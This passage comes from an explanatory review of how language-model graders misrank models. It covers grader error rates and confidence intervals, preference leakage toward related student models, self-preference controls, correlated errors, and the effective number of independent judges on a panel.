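The MMLU setup also shows how a weaker grader can reverse a ranking. Suppose a grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. Model A answers those 80 and 5 more correctly, and model B answers those 80 and 10 more correctly. On the other 20 questions, the grader rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, so it scores A at 95% and B at 90%, even though B is more accurate. Even a grader with high agreement can misrank models that are close. If it agrees with the true labels on 98%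 of each model's answers, it is certain to rank two models correctly only if their accuracies differ by more than 4 points.

The limit is higher when grading is easier than answering. If the grader makes a quarter as many errors as the model, the maximum factor is 8 instead of 2. Reference answers can make grading easier. The best open grader on VerifyBench agreed with people on about 96% of a balanced set, and if it erred equally often on correct and wrong answers, the factor would be about 6. The theorem is therefore most restrictive for tasks like the Singapore one, where the grader has to find the error itself.

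### Intervals that count the grader's errors

A conventional interval around an automated score accounts only for chance variation in the sample of questions, so it narrows as the benchmark grows even if the grader's bias stays the same. Lee and colleagues simulated a grader that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. The conventional interval almost never contained the true score, except near the point where the two kinds of error cancel. An interval that also accounted for uncertainty in the grader's two acceptance rates, estimated from 200 human labels, contained the true score about 95% of the time.

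Confidence intervals that account for a grader's errors can be very wide. Lee and colleagues estimated six chatbots' win rates on Chatbot Arena from GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts, using 10% of the human votes to measure its errors. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average, too wide to separate models that differ by a few points.

Other work from 2026 includes the grader's errors in the analysis from the start. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates a model's score using a statistical model that includes the grader's true and false positive rates, and it can let those rates vary between types of output. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) provides a test for questions such as whether a model's failure rate is below a required limit. It adjusts the pass mark for uncertainty in the grader's rates, which keeps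 the test's risk of a false positive at the chosen level even in small samples. However, the test performs noticeably worse than it would if the rates were known exactly.

Besides describing the human sample, Fiedler asks authors to state whether a score is corrected and which sources of chance its interval covers. They should also report both rates and the difference in the grader's quality between the models compared, with intervals. If the interval for that difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against using the same rates for those models. The mathematics comparison shows that using the same rates may still be unsafe when the interval includes zero.

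## Preference leakage: graders that favour related models

Corrections for a grader's errors can fail when the grader is more lenient with one model than with another. A grader may be more lenient with a model it is related to. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger model, then use the same stronger model to grade the new one. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) found in *Preference Leakage* that this can inflate the new model's score.

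They call the model that writes the training answers the generator and the model that learns from them the student. The generator and the judge can be related in three ways:

- They are the same model.
- One inherits from the other, through fine-tuning or training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT.

Preference leakage is a judge's bias towards related models, such as those trained on its outputs, whereas self-preference is a bias towards its own answers. Leaving the judge out of a leaderboard avoids self-preference but not preference leakage, because models trained on the judge's outputs are still ranked. Vicuna and Alpaca, which were trained on outputs from GPT models, appeared on three popular benchmarks that used GPT-4 as the judge. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so outsiders often can't tell which models were trained on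 the judge's outputs.

### Measuring the leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the trained models in pairs on two sets of mostly open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

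Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j judges. To calculate each student's preference leakage score, subtract the average of its win rates under the two judges from W(i, i), then divide by that average. The final score is the mean over both students.

In one comparison, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini. The first rate is 19.9% above the average of the two, 45.95%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as the judge and 44.9% with GPT-4o, so its win rate with Gemini is 16.9% above its average. The preference leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, which is 18.4%.

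If g is the gap between the two judges and a is the student's average win rate, the score simplifies to

g / 4a(1 − a)

For evenly matched students, the score therefore equals the gap in percentage points. If one student wins 80% of the time on average, the same gap gives a score more than 1.5 times as large.

| Generators and judges | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
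| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Every large score involves Gemini, although Li and colleagues conclude that the bias is widespread. GPT-4o and Llama hardly differ in how they judge each other's students. This could mean that neither favours its own student, or that both like the same style and favour both students equally. The score can't distinguish these cases because it only compares judges with each other. Human labels for 100 of the questions suggest that Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

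### Which relations and tasks matter most

The next results are for the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation between generator and judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The generator is itself a student of the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| The generator is itself a student of the judge, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family, similar versions | 8.9% |
| Same family, older versions as judges | 2.8% |

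A judge's influence thus remains almost as strong when one student model generates the training data for the next. The weaker relation may not be the only reason for the low score in the last row. The older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, are less capable, so their verdicts may be more random, which would shrink the gap between them regardless of their preferences.

The score also depends heavily on the training method. It was only 5.2% when the generators picked the better of two existing answers for the student to learn from, rather than writing their own. It was −2.7% when the student merely saw four of the generator's answers in its prompt. The score rose steadily with the generator's share of the training data. The smallest students had the highest scores, perhaps because they learn little beyond features that recur constantly, such as formatting.

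Leakage was lowest on mathematics and higher on programming and writing. This suggests that leakage is less of a problem for correctness labels, since a question with one right answer leaves less room for a grader's preferences.

To find out what the judges respond to, Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers without changing their meaning. Removing the style cut the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, removing the format cut it to 9.8%, and even changing only the wording cut it to 11.2%. Having one model rewrite both students' answers makes them more alike, which may explain part of each drop.

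The evidence from real leaderboards is limited. AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, ranked three Vicuna models an average of 1.33 places higher than people's votes did, and GPT-4 itself one place higher.

A test with human labels is more convincing. GPT-4 sometimes chose its student's answer when people preferred another model's, and it made this mistake more often than the opposite one, by 17.8 percentage points. Warning GPT-4 about the bias or paraphrasing the text didn't help, but adjusting its verdicts using similar comparisons from a held-out set cut the difference to 7.3 points.

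### Self-recognition

An earlier explanation for self-preference was that models recognize their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model rating its own text above other text that people consider equally good. They found that a model's preference for its own text increased roughly linearly with its ability to recognize that text. They also fine-tuned models until recognition was nearly perfect, to look for signs that recognition causes the preference.

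Preference leakage doesn't seem to depend on judges recognizing their students' answers. When Li and colleagues asked the judges to identify those answers, accuracy was between 30% and 53%, no better than guessing. But a small classifier could tell the three generators' students apart 82% of the time, so the answers do carry a recognizable style, and a judge can apparently favour that style without identifying its source.

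### Separating bias from merit

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on tasks with objectively correct answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, and much of that preference was justified because the answers were correct. But when they answered incorrectly, stronger models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answer.

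Even this doesn't prove favouritism, because a model's own mistakes are all on questions it failed to solve, which are also the ones it is likely to grade worst. Suppose a grader and another model each solve 800 of 1,000 questions. Without reference answers, the grader accepts every correct answer, half of the wrong answers to questions it failed, and 5% of the wrong answers to questions it solved.

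All 200 of the grader's own mistakes are on questions it failed, so it scores itself at 90%. If only half of the other model's mistakes are on those questions, the grader scores that model at 85.5%. The grader's own score is 4.5 points higher even though it has no preference for its own text.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They recorded how strongly a judge favoured its own wrong answer over a correct one, then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. In the example above, the swap would not change the judge's preference.

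Across nine datasets and 16 models, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. Some reductions exceeded 100% because judges favoured other models' mistakes more than their own. Capping these at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

Some bias remained, especially in larger models. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers a 62% chance of beating a correct one, 19 percentage points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. The effect reversed on the kinds of news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries less than other models', by 18 points on one dataset and 23 on the other, although GPT-5 rather than people decided which summaries were inferior.

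The control changes the explanation for the bias, but a benchmark score of 90% is still wrong if the model answers only 80% of the questions correctly.

Comparisons between model families need a similar control. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models from 2024 judge each other's answers. Qwen picked its own family's answers 16 points more often than other families' answers, while Yi did not pick its own more often. This difference mostly reflects answer quality rather than bias, since Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst.

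Awuni and colleagues instead compared different judges' verdicts on the same family's answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the time with Yi as the judge and 42.1% with the other three judges, a difference of 7.6 points. All four families favoured their own answers, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adding human labels as a measure of quality, on the 248 comparisons that had them, did not weaken the effect. Accounting for how predictable the text was to the judge reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, though that doesn't show that predictability causes the preference.

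Results for newer models are mixed. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 rated its own outputs 0.86 points higher than others on average, Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own 0.51 points higher, and Grok 4.3 rated its own 0.67 points lower. These raw gaps are not adjusted for differences in quality, and the apparent self-preference disappeared in a controlled comparison.

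*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in medical answers. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, and it favoured other answers from its family by about as much. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names does little to prevent it. The comparison is with other models' opinions, so the result doesn't show that the favoured answers were worse.

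### Models that make the same mistakes

A grader can also favour an unrelated model because the two make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance.

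Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key for grading the others. An invented example shows what this does:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both the model and the grader are right | 55% | 76% |
| Only the model is right | 5% | 14% |
| Only the grader is right | 25% | 4% |
| Both are wrong | 15% | 6% |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Score, if 60% of shared failures match | 64% | 79.6% |

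The grader accepts whatever matches its own answer, so A gets credit for mistakes it shares with the grader, and B loses credit on questions the grader can't answer. The gap between the models shrinks from 30 points to under 16. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. Graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

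Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are, called CAPA. It has the same form as Cohen's κ:

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option. The expected agreement, c_exp, assumes that the models are right independently of each other and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. With average probabilities p₁ and p₂ on the correct option and m options per question, it is

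c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) / (m − 1)

Suppose two models are each right on 80% of four-option questions and always fully confident. Independent models with this accuracy would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 65.3% of the questions. If the two models are both right on 70% and choose the same wrong option on another 6%, they agree on 76%, and κₚ is 0.31. Unlike Cohen's κ, κₚ doesn't rise just because both models are accurate. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, which a simple correlation of errors does not.

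Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' free-text answers to hard questions, without giving the graders reference answers. Graders gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

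Goel and colleagues describe graders' higher scores for similar models as an affinity bias, like that of a recruiter who prefers similar candidates. But a grader that accepted exactly the answers that matched its own would also give similar models higher scores, without any preference for them. The study can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers note that they have not established causation.

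### How many independent opinions a panel holds

A panel of graders from different companies looks like a remedy for all these biases. It helps less if the graders share errors. Suppose k graders have equally variable errors, with an average correlation of ρ between them. Their average error rate is then only as precise as that of

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent graders. If ρ is 0, n equals k. If ρ is 0.4, nine graders are worth about two, and no number of further graders can raise n above 1/0.4 = 2.5.

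*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences, asking whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Each pair had 100 human labels, and the majority label counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

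The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, though identifying the best member requires human labels. Choosing one model per family didn't help, since the three most similar pairs each contained models from different companies. Having the models reason first raised the correlation to 0.46.

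People disagreed about many of these items, but that doesn't explain the whole result. On the items where at least 80% of people gave the same label, n was only 2.7.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels that included newer models on 400 pairs of answers from the second version of RewardBench:

| Panel | Members | Average accuracy | Error correlation | n | Accuracy of the majority |
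|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 63% | 0.18 | 3.8 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Those six plus five small open models | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Three of the strongest models thus count as only 1.4 independent judges, yet they form the most accurate panel. A higher n means more varied errors, which doesn't help if the extra members are often wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* also found that errors stayed correlated when each vendor's higher-tier model was the judge.

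Ignoring the correlation also makes results look too certain, because ten judges' votes on 100 pairs aren't 1,000 independent observations. When Hossain and colleagues treated every vote as independent, up to 28% of their comparisons showed a significant difference that was no longer significant when they counted each pair once.

Like Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues, they found that more accurate models share more of their errors. Wrong labels could produce part of this pattern, because strong models that all give the right answer to a mislabelled question appear to make the same mistake. If 5% of the labels were wrong and three judges independently erred on one pair in 30, each judge would differ from the labels on 8% of the pairs. The correlation between any two judges' apparent errors would be 0.56, the same as for the three strong models in the table.

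Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels by flipping up to 10% of them at random, which hardly changed the correlation. But they did this for the small open models, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference. Kohli avoided the second version of RewardBench because models had supplied some of its labels. Having people recheck the pairs that all three strong models supposedly got wrong would show how many of those errors are real.

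### Whether a reference answer removes the bias

Most of these experiments gave the grader no reference answer. Chauhan and colleagues did provide one in their check of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a grader, and found no sign of self-preference. Half of the 400 answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash itself and half from GPT-4o. The table shows κ for each half:

| | Gemini's own answers | GPT-4o's answers |
|---|---|---|
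| Annotator 1 and annotator 2 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Grader and annotator 1 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Grader and annotator 2 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

The sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, so these figures can be converted to counts. The grader disagreed with annotator 1 on about 3 of its own answers and about 2 of GPT-4o's, and with annotator 2 on about 8 of its own and about 7 of GPT-4o's.

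These differences are small, but the errors could still be in opposite directions for the two models. If annotator 2 was always right, the 8 disagreements could all be wrong answers of its own that Gemini accepted, and the 7 could all be correct GPT-4o answers that it rejected. Gemini would then have favoured itself by 7.5 points in this sample, and the values of κ would be the same. The actual errors are probably more mixed, but checking this would require counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers for each model.

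Giving the grader a reference answer may also hide a bias by making fewer verdicts debatable. Suppose a grader accepts its own answers 10 percentage points more often than other models' answers when the verdict is debatable. If 40% of all answers are debatable, the bias raises the grader's score for itself by 4 points. If a reference reduces that share to 3%, the same bias adds only 0.3 points, which is far too little to detect with 400 answers.

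The evidence suggests that using criteria that are easier to verify reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Preference leakage was lowest in mathematics, but not absent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that on HealthBench one small Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while the Llama models showed no strong self-preference. The bias was lower on criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites this paper as evidence that self-preference persists even when the criteria are fully objective.

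A better test would use only debatable answers, such as incomplete lists or unusual notation, with equal numbers from related and unrelated models. Trained verifiers need this test too, because they could have learned to be lenient towards answers like those of the model that labelled their training data. xVerify was trained mostly on GPT-4o's labels and CompassVerifier partly on DeepSeek-V3's.

A reference answer written by a model can bias the grading, because other models that make the same mistakes get credit for them. Choosing a grader from another company doesn't prevent this.
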